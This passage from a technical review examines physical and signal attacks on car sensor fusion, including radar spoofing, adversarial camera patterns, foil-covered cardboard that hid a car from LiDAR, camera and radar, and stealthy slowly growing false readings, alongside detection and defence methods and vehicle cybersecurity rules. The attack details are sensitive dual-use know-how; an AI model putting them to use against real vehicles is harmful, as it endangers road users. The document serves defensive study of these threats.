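RRPN reverses the order used by the detectors in the other study. It uses radar to propose where objects might be and then examines only those parts of the image, so it never examines an object that the radar misses. The radar signals in this test were simulated, and the shares depend on how well the researchers could attack each sensor. Even so, the results show that camera dominance comes from a network's design and is not a general property of radar and camera fusion.

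### Radar attacks the study did not try

Zhou and colleagues set the proportion of false or missing radar points, or the size of the distance error, but did not search for the changes that would do the most damage, as an attacker would. If a detector discards radar points that match nothing in the image, the obvious response is to put false points where the image shows a vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues' LiDAR attack, described earlier, rarely worked on most networks until the false points lined up with a real car in the image.

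These results do not show that cameras are inherently easier to attack than radar. Neither the camera attacks nor the radar attacks were optimised for the networks, but this weakens radar attacks more, because a badly placed radar point is easy to discard while a strong blur destroys information wherever it falls. A blur and a distance error also cannot be compared on a common scale.

None of the three radar attacks targeted speed, and the radar results omit the study's only score that includes speed errors. A detector could have a perfect mAP and still get every car's speed wrong. This is a serious gap for collision warnings, which depend heavily on closing speed.

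A production system that takes distance and speed from the radar, as openpilot did under its older rules, may therefore have the opposite weakness for those two measurements. The results for CRN and RADIANT are of little use for judging a warning system built this way.

### Camera attacks on LiDAR and camera networks

Sparse radar data cannot be the only reason why camera attacks succeed, because they also work on networks that use LiDAR, which supplies detailed measurements of shape and distance. In a preprint of *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues explain this with a single layer of a network. Suppose the layer combines image features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_k$ into fused features $c_i$, with weights $w$ and $u$:

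$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_k u_{ik}\,b_k$$

If an attack changes one image feature $a_1$ by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\,\Delta$$

The LiDAR features are the same before and after the attack, so they do not reduce the change it causes. Similarly, the radar's measurements cancelled out of the Kalman filter's error equation. A real network is nonlinear and has many layers, so later layers may suppress or amplify the error.

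Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested six LiDAR and camera fusion networks, plus the camera-only BEVFormer, on 375 frames from nuScenes. They left the LiDAR data unaltered and first searched for the parts of the image where changes did the most damage, then designed printed patterns to make each network miss objects. Four of the fusion networks and BEVFormer were sensitive mainly where there were objects, while BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU were sensitive everywhere, including on empty road.

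That difference determined whether a pattern on the road could hide nearby objects. The pattern cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.886 to 0.553, but changed the other networks' scores by less than 2 percent. The camera-only network, BEVFormer, was among those barely affected, so two fused networks had a weakness that it did not. Yet BEVFusion-MIT scored higher during the attack than BEVFormer did without one (0.519), because adding LiDAR had made it a much better detector.

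Fusion gave a little protection when the pattern was on the target object. The fused networks' average confidence in the object fell 79 percent, from 0.728 to 0.156, while BEVFormer's fell 90 percent, from 0.955 to 0.095. However, one fused network, TransFusion, ended up with lower confidence than BEVFormer.

The study's physical test was limited to 30 recorded frames, in which the researchers replaced the front images with photographs of pedestrians taken on a closed road with a camera on a tripod. The LiDAR data still came from the original recordings. With the pattern in place, average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) also attributes the weaknesses of such detectors mainly to image features.

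### Hiding a car from three sensors at once

An attack on one sensor may fail if the car acts on any sensor's report. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to hide a parked car from LiDAR, camera and radar together. Their attack uses pieces of cardboard covered with metal foil and a coloured pattern:

- The foil reflects part of the radar signal away from the radar. It does not need to cover the whole car, only to weaken the car's echo below the radar's detection threshold.
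- The coloured pattern is an adversarial example for the camera's neural network.
- The cardboard adds LiDAR points in places where they mislead the LiDAR's neural network, and blocks some of the car's own points.

The researchers calculated the size, position, angle and pattern of each piece for a particular road and target car. They then drove a Lincoln MKZ research car towards a Honda saloon, starting 30 m away and ending 5 m away, while two drones held the pieces in place. The pieces had a total area of about 0.25 m², the same as a sheet of A2 paper.

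| | Frames recorded | LiDAR detected the car | Camera detected the car | Radar detected the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objects | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Two objects held by drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| No objects, separate test | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects mounted on the car | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

In the drone test, all three sensors missed the car in 90 percent of frames. For the test in the last row, the researchers disguised the objects as an advertising poster and part of a roof sign. Mounting the objects on the car also avoids having to keep drones aligned with it, which would be difficult if the car were moving.

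The attack still worked in about 90 percent of frames when the drones were 15 cm out of position or the objects were turned 12 degrees too far. Approaching from one side or having another vehicle pass by made little difference.

The attack worked best at longer range. No sensor detected the car until the research car was 15 m away, and at least one sensor detected it in 5 percent of frames between 15 and 10 m and 24 percent between 10 and 5 m. At 20 mph (32 km/h), the fastest approach speed, the MathWorks rule would issue a warning at about 21 m, but no sensor detected the car at that distance. A car braking hard, at 0.8 $g$, needs only about 5 m to stop from 20 mph, so emergency braking could still have prevented a collision if the software had detected the car reliably at 10 m.

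Zhu and colleagues argue that tracking software would discard such scattered detections as false alarms. They fed their perception results into Baidu's Apollo software, where the simulated car stopped 8 m short of the target without the objects but hit it in both scenes when they were present. The research car did not crash.

The tests are less informative about faster traffic. At closing speeds above about 11 m/s (41 km/h), the warning under the MathWorks rule comes before the gap has shrunk to 30 m, where the tests began. The objects would have to hide the car from further away, which the researchers did not test.

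The researchers also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detection software and could choose the road and the target in advance. They used publicly available detectors for the camera and LiDAR, and analysed each frame separately. A production system would probably have a tracker that kept a record of a car it had detected before reaching the objects.

### How much harder a joint attack is

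Zhu and colleagues used 100 scenes from KITTI, with simulated radar signals, to compare several ways of designing the objects. They also tested an earlier attack, a 3D-printed object on the car's roof that other researchers designed to fool only the camera and LiDAR.

| Method | LiDAR missed the car | Camera missed the car | Radar missed the car | All three missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object for camera and LiDAR | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
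| Cardboard objects in random positions | 7% | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| Cardboard objects, general-purpose search | 67% | 79% | 65% | 34% |
| Cardboard objects, researchers' own method | 98% | 97% | 99% | 94% |

In each row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three, as it would be if the sensors failed independently:

$$0.67 \times 0.79 \times 0.65 = 0.34$$

An attack that deceives each sensor about 70 percent of the time therefore hides the car from all three only about a third of the time. A joint attack has to work almost perfectly on each sensor and keep working as the victim approaches.

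The roof object is the clearest evidence here that adding a radar can help. It hid the car from both the camera and the LiDAR in about 48 percent of scenes, but never from the radar. This protection depends on a rule that lets the system act on the radar alone. The attack was also designed without considering radar, and the protection almost disappeared once Zhu and colleagues took radar into account.

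The cardboard objects were just as effective against the networks that fuse camera and radar data. With objects designed for each network, CRFNet went from detecting every target vehicle to detecting 4 percent of them, and LFusion and RRPN detected none.

In a joint phantom attack, the false image and the false distance measurement have to appear in the same place at the same time. Khan and colleagues propose such an attack on camera and LiDAR, and estimate that the two signals would have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers up to 1.5 m in that time. The attacker would also need to know roughly how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. Khan and colleagues simulated the attack by adding pictures of pedestrians and matching LiDAR points to KITTI recordings. The simulation tests how the fusion software responds to false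 data, but not whether an attacker could produce that data on a road.

### Joint attacks on production cars

Only 7 of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey attack sensor fusion. Four of those seven interfere with more than one sensor, and only Zhu and colleagues' study includes radar. Khan and colleagues say such studies are scarce because researchers need costly equipment, expertise in several fields and access to fusion software that carmakers keep secret, and because common driving simulators do not model physical attacks on several sensors at once.

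None of the 48 studies demonstrates a joint attack on the radar and camera of a production car. The closest is the Lincoln test, but the researchers fitted that car with their own sensors and detection software. Zhu and colleagues later summarised the work in a conference poster, which adds no test on a production system. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that production cars are safe from such attacks, since hardly anyone appears to have tried.

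An attacker targeting a typical car with collision warning would avoid two of the difficulties of the Lincoln test. The car has no LiDAR, so the attacker would have one fewer sensor to deceive. The attacker may also not need a joint attack, because deceiving one sensor is enough to hide an obstacle under the agreement rule or create a phantom under the either-sensor rule.

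## Can comparing two sensors reveal which one is false?

If an attacker deceives only one sensor, the two reports may conflict. Suppose the lead vehicle is 40 m ahead, the camera measures 40 m, and the attacker makes the radar report 55 m. The software can detect the conflict by subtracting one distance from the other, but it needs more information to identify the false sensor or recover the true distance, which the warning depends on.

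### Why two reports are not enough

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors any method of calculation can tolerate. A method that recovers the truth despite $q$ false sensors exists only if

$$|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

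Here $z$ is the difference between two possible situations, such as a car at 40 m and a car at 55 m. As in the Kalman filter, $A$ describes motion and $C$ describes measurement. $T$ is the number of successive measurements. The left side is the number of sensors whose readings would differ between the two situations.

In the example, the two sensors report different distances and $q$ is 1, so the condition fails. Either the car is at 40 m and the radar is false, or it is at 55 m and the camera is false. Both explanations require exactly one false sensor and fit the data perfectly. Measuring for longer does not help if the intruder keeps the false report consistent.

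The count cannot exceed the number of sensors, so recovery requires that fewer than half of them be false. Three or four sensors can usually tolerate one false sensor, and five can tolerate two, but two sensors can tolerate none. The abstract of the journal version, *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, rules out recovery only when more than half are false. The proof also rules it out when exactly half are false, which is the situation in a car with one radar and one camera when either is false.

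*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates this limit to error-correcting codes. If someone sends each bit of a message twice, the receiver can detect that one copy has changed but not which one. With three copies, the receiver can correct the error by majority vote.

Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the software has an exact linear model of the motion, that the same sensors stay false throughout, and that the other sensors make no errors. They also allowed a false sensor to report any value. Noise makes recovery harder because a slightly false reading can look like an ordinary error.

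Mo and Sinopoli (2014) concluded in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* that if an attacker can manipulate at least half the measurements, the best estimator for the worst case ignores all of them and relies on what was known beforehand. Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2012) found in *Robust detection in the presence of integrity attacks* that the same threshold matters for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an obstacle is present. A carmaker is unlikely to design for this worst case alone, because radar and camera data are nearly always genuine.

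### Voting with intervals

A third sensor can help software identify a false one through Marzullo's interval method. The software converts each measurement to an interval that should contain the true value, and the designer chooses how many false intervals, $f$, to tolerate. With $n$ sensors, the result runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least $n-f$ intervals. The software then rejects any sensor whose interval does not overlap the result.

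Suppose each interval extends three typical errors either side of the measurement. The camera's 40 m becomes 31 to 49 m, and an honest radar's 40 m becomes 38.5 to 41.5 m. Add a third sensor, independent of the other two, whose interval is 38 to 44 m. With two sensors the method can tolerate no false interval, and with three it can tolerate one:

| Radar reports | Result with two sensors | Result with three sensors |
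|---|---|---|
| 40 m (true) | 38.5 to 41.5 m | 38 to 44 m |
| 47 m (false) | 45.5 to 48.5 m; wrong, no conflict detected | 38 to 48.5 m; contains the truth, no conflict detected |
| 55 m (false) | No overlap; false sensor unknown | 38 to 44 m; radar rejected |

With a third sensor, the system can identify a large falsification and limit the damage from a small one. With only two sensors, a system that tolerated one false interval would have to treat every point in either interval as a possible true value, so an attacker could make the result as wide as they liked.

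Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, studied an attacker who tries to widen the result without having a sensor rejected. They found that the attacker does the most damage by compromising the most precise sensors. In the example, a false radar that reports 32.5 m can make the three-sensor result 13 m wide, while a false camera cannot make it wider than 6 m.

An intruder on a shared network can also read the other sensors' reports before sending a false one. Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first.

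Their later paper, *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, also uses past measurements. Suppose the result 0.05 seconds ago was 38.5 to 44.5 m and the gap must be closing at 5 to 15 m/s. The vehicle must now be between 37.75 and 44.25 m away. Combining this with the 38 to 48.5 m in the table leaves 38 to 44.25 m, which no longer overlaps the radar's false interval, so the software can reject the radar. Ivanov and colleagues proved that using past measurements never makes the result wider. They tested the method in simulation and on an unmanned ground robot, not on a car's radar and camera.

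### The cost of a sensitive check

Even honest sensors rarely agree exactly, so a cross-check (a test of whether the two reports are consistent) needs a threshold. With typical distance errors of 3 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the radar, the difference between them has a typical spread of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} = 3.04\ \text{m}$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the software makes 20 independent checks a second, the threshold determines how often it raises a false alarm:

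| False alarms per check | Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.8 m | 5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 m | 50 seconds |
| 1 in 72,000 | 13.2 m | 1 hour |
| 1 in 720,000 | 14.7 m | 10 hours |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would make the check useless on the road. If the threshold were set to give one false alarm in ten hours of driving, someone who drives an hour a day would still get one about every ten days. With that threshold, a false radar distance 5 m too long would typically go undetected for about a minute.

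The threshold also depends on distance. If the camera's error grows with the square of the distance, the error at 80 m is 12 m, and the ten-hour threshold rises to 58 m. At 20 m, the error is 0.75 m and the threshold is about 4.4 m. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, a radar distance falsified by just under this threshold would delay the MathWorks warning by about 0.4 seconds.

False speeds are more dangerous. With typical speed errors of 2 m/s for the camera and 0.1 m/s for the radar, the ten-hour threshold is 9.7 m/s. An attacker could lower the radar's measured closing speed from 10 to 5 m/s and escape detection for about five seconds on average. If the software used the radar's speed, it would issue the warning at 9.2 m instead of 24.8 m, almost 1.6 seconds later.

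### Checks over time

A small difference between two sensors that persists is more suspicious than a large one that appears once. Differences above 7.8 m on three successive checks would occur by chance only about once every 14 hours. Park, Ivanov and colleagues designed a detector that looks for inconsistencies between pairs of sensors and likewise allows for temporary faults.

Another method, called CUSUM, adds up the excess differences:

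$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + r_k - b)$$

Here $r_k$ is the radar distance minus the camera distance at check $k$, and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The software raises an alarm when the sum $S_k$ passes a limit, and keeps a second sum for differences in the other direction. With an allowance of 2 m and a limit of 30 m, false alarms would be rarer than one in ten hours. The approximate average times to detect a constant false distance are:

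| Error in the radar distance | Single check, 14.7 m threshold | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 3 m | 14 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 5 m | 1 minute | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 m | 0.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

This is a large improvement. Murguia (2017) also notes, in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, that measurement history helps particularly against small, persistent attacks. But the table assumes the errors are independent from one check to the next. If a dip in the road makes the camera's distance estimate wrong by 5 m for two seconds, the running sum raises an alarm even though nobody has attacked the car. Increasing the allowance to prevent this also lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected.

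### Slowly growing falsehoods

Many detectors compare each sensor with the filter's prediction instead of with the other sensor. A chi-squared detector, for example, raises an alarm if the squared difference is larger than the expected errors would explain. Like the gate described earlier, it can miss a false value that grows slowly enough for the prediction to follow.

Suppose the false radar distance grows by 0.1 m at each update in the earlier filter, which gave the radar 39 percent of the weight. After five seconds it is 10 m too long, but it has never differed from the filter's prediction by more than about 0.5 m, and a difference of 0.64 m would be ordinary.

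Mo and Sinopoli, in *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, showed how to calculate the largest disturbance an attacker can cause without triggering a chi-squared detector. A direct comparison with the camera would work better here than that detector. The running sum described above would catch the same false distance after a little over two seconds, when the error would be about 4.5 m.

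More elaborate statistics cannot always replace a second sensor. Bai and Gupta, in *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor*, analysed a system with one sensor, in which the quantity $x$ changes from step to step as

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is random. The attacker simulates an imaginary system with the same $a$ and the same kind of randomness, and sends its measurements instead of the real ones. The false data have exactly the right statistical properties, so no statistical test can distinguish them from real data. If $a$ is at least 1 in size, the error can grow without limit.

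The distance to a lead vehicle resembles the case $a = 1$ because it does not tend to return to a standard value. An attacker who controls a car's only distance sensor could therefore report an imaginary vehicle that moves and fluctuates like a real one. An uncompromised camera defeats this deception because it measures the real vehicle.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) extends the analysis to attackers who accept some risk of detection, and calculates how much more damage they can do as a result. Its limits on that damage hold for any detection test, but it studies false commands to a system's actuators, not false sensor data.

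### Motion and physics as further witnesses

The proof that two sensors are not enough assumes that any distance or change in distance is possible. Fawzi and colleagues point out that prior knowledge can narrow the possibilities, and a good deal of it is available in a car.

Physical limits can show which sensor is false. If the radar distance jumps from 40 to 55 m in 0.05 seconds, the vehicle would have to move away at 300 m/s. A steady camera reading of 40 m is then far more credible, so the software can identify the radar reading as false. Ma and colleagues kept their false camera data within fixed ranges because an anomaly detector might filter out implausible values. A limit on acceleration might still have exposed one of their attacks.

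Comparing the radar's Doppler speed with the change in its measured distance can expose fairly small errors. If the radar measures a closing speed of 10 m/s but the measured distance shrinks by only 8 m in one second, the 2 m difference is four times the radar's typical distance error. The check misses a constant error, however, because adding 15 m to every distance reading doesn't change how fast the distance shrinks.

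A car can also check its sensors against its own motion. When it brakes and slows by 3 m/s, the closing speed should fall by 3 m/s unless the lead vehicle also changes speed. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) propose making small, deliberate control changes to expose false sensors. Their method requires some sensors that the attacker cannot reach, and they tested it in a simulation of a drone's navigation system. In a car, such a test could expose a recorded or imaginary vehicle, but not an attacker who adds 5 m to each genuine measurement, because the measured gap would still change correctly.

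These tests work best when an attacker falsifies data suddenly or carelessly. An additional measurement provides independent evidence only if the attacker cannot falsify it together with the first, so a radar's distance, speed and direction readings count as one source when an attacker controls all its data.

### Brake, ignore or hand over

When the evidence doesn't show which sensor is false, the car still has to act. If both sensors report a vehicle and disagree only about its distance, using the shorter distance does little harm. In the example, if the vehicle were really 55 m away and the car used 40 m, the warning would come 1.5 seconds early at a closing speed of 10 m/s.

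The choice is harder when only one sensor reports an object. Braking follows the either-sensor rule and ignoring the object follows the agreement rule, so each has the weaknesses described earlier. Hallyburton and colleagues faced this choice with a camera and LiDAR, where a conflict could mean that an attacker had added a false object to one sensor's data or removed a real one from the other's. Their software could not distinguish the two cases, so it treated every such object as false. In an attack that replayed old LiDAR data in reverse, this reduced the number of false tracks by a factor of five, but the software still missed real objects.

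Handing over to the driver helps because the driver can look through the windscreen, and the attacker has probably not deceived them. But the handover takes time, and a distracted driver may need longer than the 1.2 seconds that the MathWorks rule allows. If the car also switches off automatic braking after a conflict, an attacker can disable it with any false reading large enough for the cross-check to detect, even an unconvincing one.

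## Which defences have been tested, and do vehicle rules require any?

A cross-check needs a second sensor that the attacker has not interfered with. A radar can also check its own measurements, because it chooses the signal it transmits and a real echo must be a copy of that signal. If the radar varies the signal unpredictably, false echoes prepared in advance will not match it.

### Unpredictable radar signals

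One method is to start each chirp at a random phase. The radar subtracts the phases it chose from whatever comes back. Real echoes then line up from chirp to chirp and reinforce each other in the second Fourier transform, but false echoes sent without knowledge of the phases $\phi_n$ do not. For $N$ chirps of equal strength, the average power at the peak is

$$\text{real: } \left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} 1\right|^2 = N^2, \qquad \text{false: } \operatorname{E}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i\phi_n}\right|^2 = N$$

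The radar in *Who is in Control?* sent 128 chirps per measurement, so a false echo as strong as a real one would lose more than 99 percent of its peak power. In the study's test, the false object's signal spread out and had no distinct peak. When the radar varied the starting frequency instead, the attack had no meaningful effect.

The study gives no detection or false-alarm rates for this test, and its attacker did not adapt to the defence. The attacker's equipment needed 1 to 3 microseconds to recognise a 30-microsecond chirp. If it could also measure the phase in that time, it might be able to fake the rest of the chirp accurately.

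The smeared signal still carries energy, so an attacker who transmits strongly enough can use it as noise to hide real objects. This defence may therefore only turn spoofing into jamming. Ordean and Garcia do not expect phase randomisation to be particularly effective against their attacks unless the radar also filters the signal. They consider varying the starting frequency more promising.

If an attacker's chirp starts at the wrong frequency, the false object appears at the wrong distance. When the chirp's frequency rises by 10 MHz per microsecond, a 1 MHz error moves the object by 15 m. Suppose the radar has a 1,000 MHz band and each chirp covers 200 MHz, so the chirp can start anywhere in an 800 MHz range. An attacker who guesses at random will come within 1 MHz of the right starting frequency about once in 400 chirps.

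Noise needs a much looser match. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) gives the probability that two randomly placed chirps share at least a fraction $x$ of their band. With $B$ for the width of a chirp and $L$ for the range of possible starts, it is

$$p = \frac{2(1-x)B}{L}\left(1-\frac{(1-x)B}{2L}\right)$$

In the example, the two chirps share at least half their band 23 percent of the time. They interfere only if they also coincide in time, which the study calculates separately. The study examines accidental interference between radars, which gives manufacturers a reason to adopt frequency hopping even if they are not worried about attackers.

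Moon, Park and Kim (2020), in *BlueFMCW*, designed a frequency-hopping radar to resist spoofing as well as interference. Jumps in frequency would normally disturb the phase comparison between chirps, so they added an algorithm that realigns the phases and preserves the radar's resolution. They tested the design only in simulation. Komissarov and Wool point out that such schemes need extra hardware and that nobody has yet shown that they work on real equipment.

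Komissarov and Wool also suggest checking signal strength, but they did not test this defence. Because their attacker has to listen before transmitting, the victim receives a few weak echoes followed by many strong ones. Weather and ordinary fading can also change an echo's strength, so the check could raise false alarms.

None of these variations stops a device like mmSpoof, which returns the radar's own signal with all its random features intact. They also do nothing against metal foil or tilted surfaces, because those produce genuine echoes.

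### Detecting false signals by their statistics

*Who is in Control?* also describes a detector that does not change the radar's signal. It calculates statistical features of each received chirp, such as the spread and skewness of its strength and phase, and looks for unusual values. After being trained on 3,000 signals without an attack, it recognised 98.9 percent of 3,000 attacked signals.

The study reports no false-alarm rate. This matters because the radar sends about 30,000 chirps a second, so even one false alarm in 1,000 chirps would mean 30 false alarms a second. Software could combine many chirps before raising an alarm, but the study did not test this.

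*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) reports both detection and false-alarm rates for spoofing with a reconfigurable surface, an electronically controlled panel that changes how it reflects radio waves. The detector recognised 9,909 of 10,000 spoofed samples and raised false alarms on 42 of 10,000 genuine ones. At twenty independent checks a second, that is a false alarm about every 12 seconds. The detector is for systems that use one signal for both communication and sensing, so its rates may not apply to an ordinary car radar.

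### Random silences

A radar can also stop transmitting at random moments and check for incoming signals. Real objects return no echoes during these pauses, so any signal the radar receives must come from another transmitter. Shoukry and others introduced this method, PyCRA, in 2015. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues extended it in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016).

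The attacker is assumed to know about the defence and to stop transmitting on noticing that the sensor has gone silent. No equipment can do this instantly, so the defence depends on detecting the attacker's signal during the delay. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so the software predicts the fade and raises an alarm if the measured signal differs too much from the prediction.

Researchers tested PyCRA on a magnetic wheel-speed sensor, not on a radar. In more than 30 experiments, the sensor detected attacks reliably if the attacker took 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to switch off. Measuring three times as often reduced that time to 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. They plot detections against false alarms for a range of thresholds but do not give a single rate for either.

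In more than 90 further experiments, PyCRA usually identified which of two signals was false if the attacker took 10 to 15 milliseconds to switch off. The sensor could then discard the false signal and continue to report the true wheel speed, which a cross-check between two sensors often can't do.

A radar would have much less time. Suppose an attacker 20 m ahead simulates an object at 50 m. After the radar stops transmitting, a real echo from 50 m would continue to arrive for 0.33 microseconds. The end of the radar's signal takes 0.07 microseconds to reach the attacker, and the end of the attacker's signal takes another 0.07 microseconds to return. An attacker who switches off within 0.2 microseconds therefore looks exactly like a real object.

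Random silences in the radar's signal might expose an attacker's equipment that takes 1 to 3 microseconds to react, because it would keep transmitting briefly after the radar stops. The radar in *Who is in Control?* took about eight samples per microsecond, which would be enough to detect this leftover signal. The silences would not expose a relay like mmSpoof, which pauses when the radar does.

Shoukry and colleagues also propose lowering the signal's strength before the radar goes silent, to make the silence harder to notice. If the amplitude falls by a factor $\beta$, the attacker needs $\beta^2$ times as long to detect the change with the same reliability. Halving the amplitude therefore gives the radar four times as long to catch the attacker. But it also cuts the power to a quarter, which would reduce the radar's range by about 30 percent while the signal is weaker.

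PyCRA assumes that nobody has tampered with the object being measured. Shoukry and colleagues considered it impractical to alter a radar's surroundings without being noticed. Zhu and colleagues later did so with a few pieces of foil-covered cardboard, which PyCRA's silent period would not have revealed.

### Recognising projected images

A camera emits no signal of its own, so it can't challenge its surroundings in this way. Software has to find the signs of an attack in the image. Alongside their projected-phantom experiments, Nassi and colleagues proposed a detector called GhostBusters. Four small neural networks each examine a different property of a detected object:

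- whether its brightness is plausible for a real object
- whether its surface looks right, since a projected sign shows the texture of the wall or tree behind it
- whether it belongs in its surroundings
- whether it has depth, judging by how parts of the image move between frames

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. The researchers reported that GhostBusters detected 99.4 percent of phantoms at a setting that produced no false alarms. They also tested it with adversarial examples, in which an attacker tries to deceive the detector as well as the car. The attacker would have to mislead several of the networks at once.

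A false alarm is dangerous here because the car would ignore a real object. Even if a test on 1,000 real objects finds no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The evaluation also concentrated on road signs, which matter less for a collision warning than vehicles and pedestrians do.

Zhou and colleagues describe three kinds of defence against printed patterns: searching the image for altered regions, filtering the image before the network processes it, and training the network on attacked images. Training on attacked images takes a lot of computation, and the network can still fail against a new kind of attack.

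### Separate scores and separate tracks

At the fusion step, Hallyburton and colleagues tested two defences in their study of intruders who control one sensor's data. Both use a camera and LiDAR. The first is a monitor that keeps a score for each track and each sensor. If a sensor detects the object, its score $L$ rises by an amount that depends on how well the measurement fits the prediction. If it misses the object, the score changes by

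$$\Delta L = \log(1-P_D)$$

where $P_D$ is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object there. Ordinary tracking software adds everything into one score, so a convincing false object in one sensor can outweigh its absence from the other.

For example, suppose each false LiDAR detection adds 3 to the score and the camera should detect a real object 90 percent of the time. Each camera miss subtracts 2.3, so the total still rises by 0.7 per update. After ten updates the total is 7, which corresponds to a 99.9 percent probability that the object is real. The monitor rejects the track because the separate scores, 30 for LiDAR and −23 for the camera, differ too much.

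The other defence tracks objects separately for each sensor, then compares the tracks. The camera software has to estimate each object's distance, which makes it harder to hide a false LiDAR object along the camera's line of sight.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested both on 36 recorded scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which a false LiDAR object made the software perceive more danger than there was:

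| System | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary fusion | 56% | 36% |
| Fusion with the monitor | 25% | 22% |
| Separate tracks | 3% | 2% |

The 3 percent represents a single scene. The monitor did not help when the intruder moved a real object's LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight, because the camera still detected something in the right direction. Comparing separate tracks reduced the additional false tracks to almost 1 percent. When the intruder replayed old LiDAR data in reverse, this comparison reduced the share of dangerous scenes from nearly 50 percent to 10 percent. The paper's introduction reports under 5 percent for all attacks, which does not match the 10 percent here.

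These results concern only phantoms. The safety score counts a scene as dangerous only if the software perceives a danger that does not exist, so an attack that removes a real vehicle counts as safe. The defences reject every object on which the sensors disagree, and the system with separate tracks missed more real objects even without an attack. The intruder used fixed settings and did not adapt to either defence.

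A radar and camera pair could use both methods, but the monitor would need a separate expected detection rate for each type of object. If a radar detects half of all pedestrians, $P_D$ is 0.5 and a missed detection lowers the score by only 0.7. A phantom pedestrian shown to the camera would therefore take longer to expose than a phantom car, because radar detects real cars more reliably.

### Trust and reliability

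Software can also keep a running estimate of how trustworthy each sensor is. Hallyburton and Pajic have studied this for groups of vehicles that share their detections, where one vehicle sending false data contradicts many others. With only two sensors, the estimate depends mostly on the designer's prior assumptions. If the designer assumes that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of controlling each sensor, then after a clear conflict the software will rate both as equally likely to be false. If the designer instead assumes that the camera is ten times as likely as the radar to be false, the software will put the probability that the camera is false at about 91 percent, and an attacker would do better to target the radar.

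Learned fusion networks can also give less weight to data that look unreliable, but in experiments by Zhou and colleagues this did not prevent large losses in performance when the camera images were blurred. They recommend that future networks estimate each sensor's reliability, check whether the sensors agree, weight them accordingly and degrade gracefully if one fails. They based these recommendations on measurements of undefended networks and did not test a network that follows them.

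Zhou and colleagues note that most research on defences deals with a single sensor. No published experiment appears to have measured how well a defence protects a radar and camera pair from an attacker who knows how the defence works. It is also unknown how many cars on sale use any of these methods against attackers.

### Cybersecurity rules

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, test its protective measures, and monitor for attacks afterwards. It does not require a particular defence for a radar or a camera.

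An annex lists threats that manufacturers have to consider, including replacing a sensor with unauthorised hardware and manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and the corresponding countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That countermeasure is suited to tampering with the car, but an attacker can send a false radar echo from another vehicle without any access. The list also covers false messages, such as counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. Manufacturers have to consider other relevant risks too, so a thorough assessment should include radar spoofing, but approval authorities have no specific test for it.

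Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, to organise this work. It sets out how to identify what needs protecting, describe possible attacks, rate their harm and feasibility, and decide what to do about the risk, but it does not prescribe technical solutions. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs. Most of the radar attacks described earlier would need a lot of each, so a manufacturer could rate them as unlikely and accept the risk.

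ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. A typical case is a camera that mistakes a picture on a billboard for a pedestrian. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not cover the same mistake if somebody put the picture there to deceive the car. Even so, a manufacturer that prevents accidental mistakes of this kind may also make such attacks harder.

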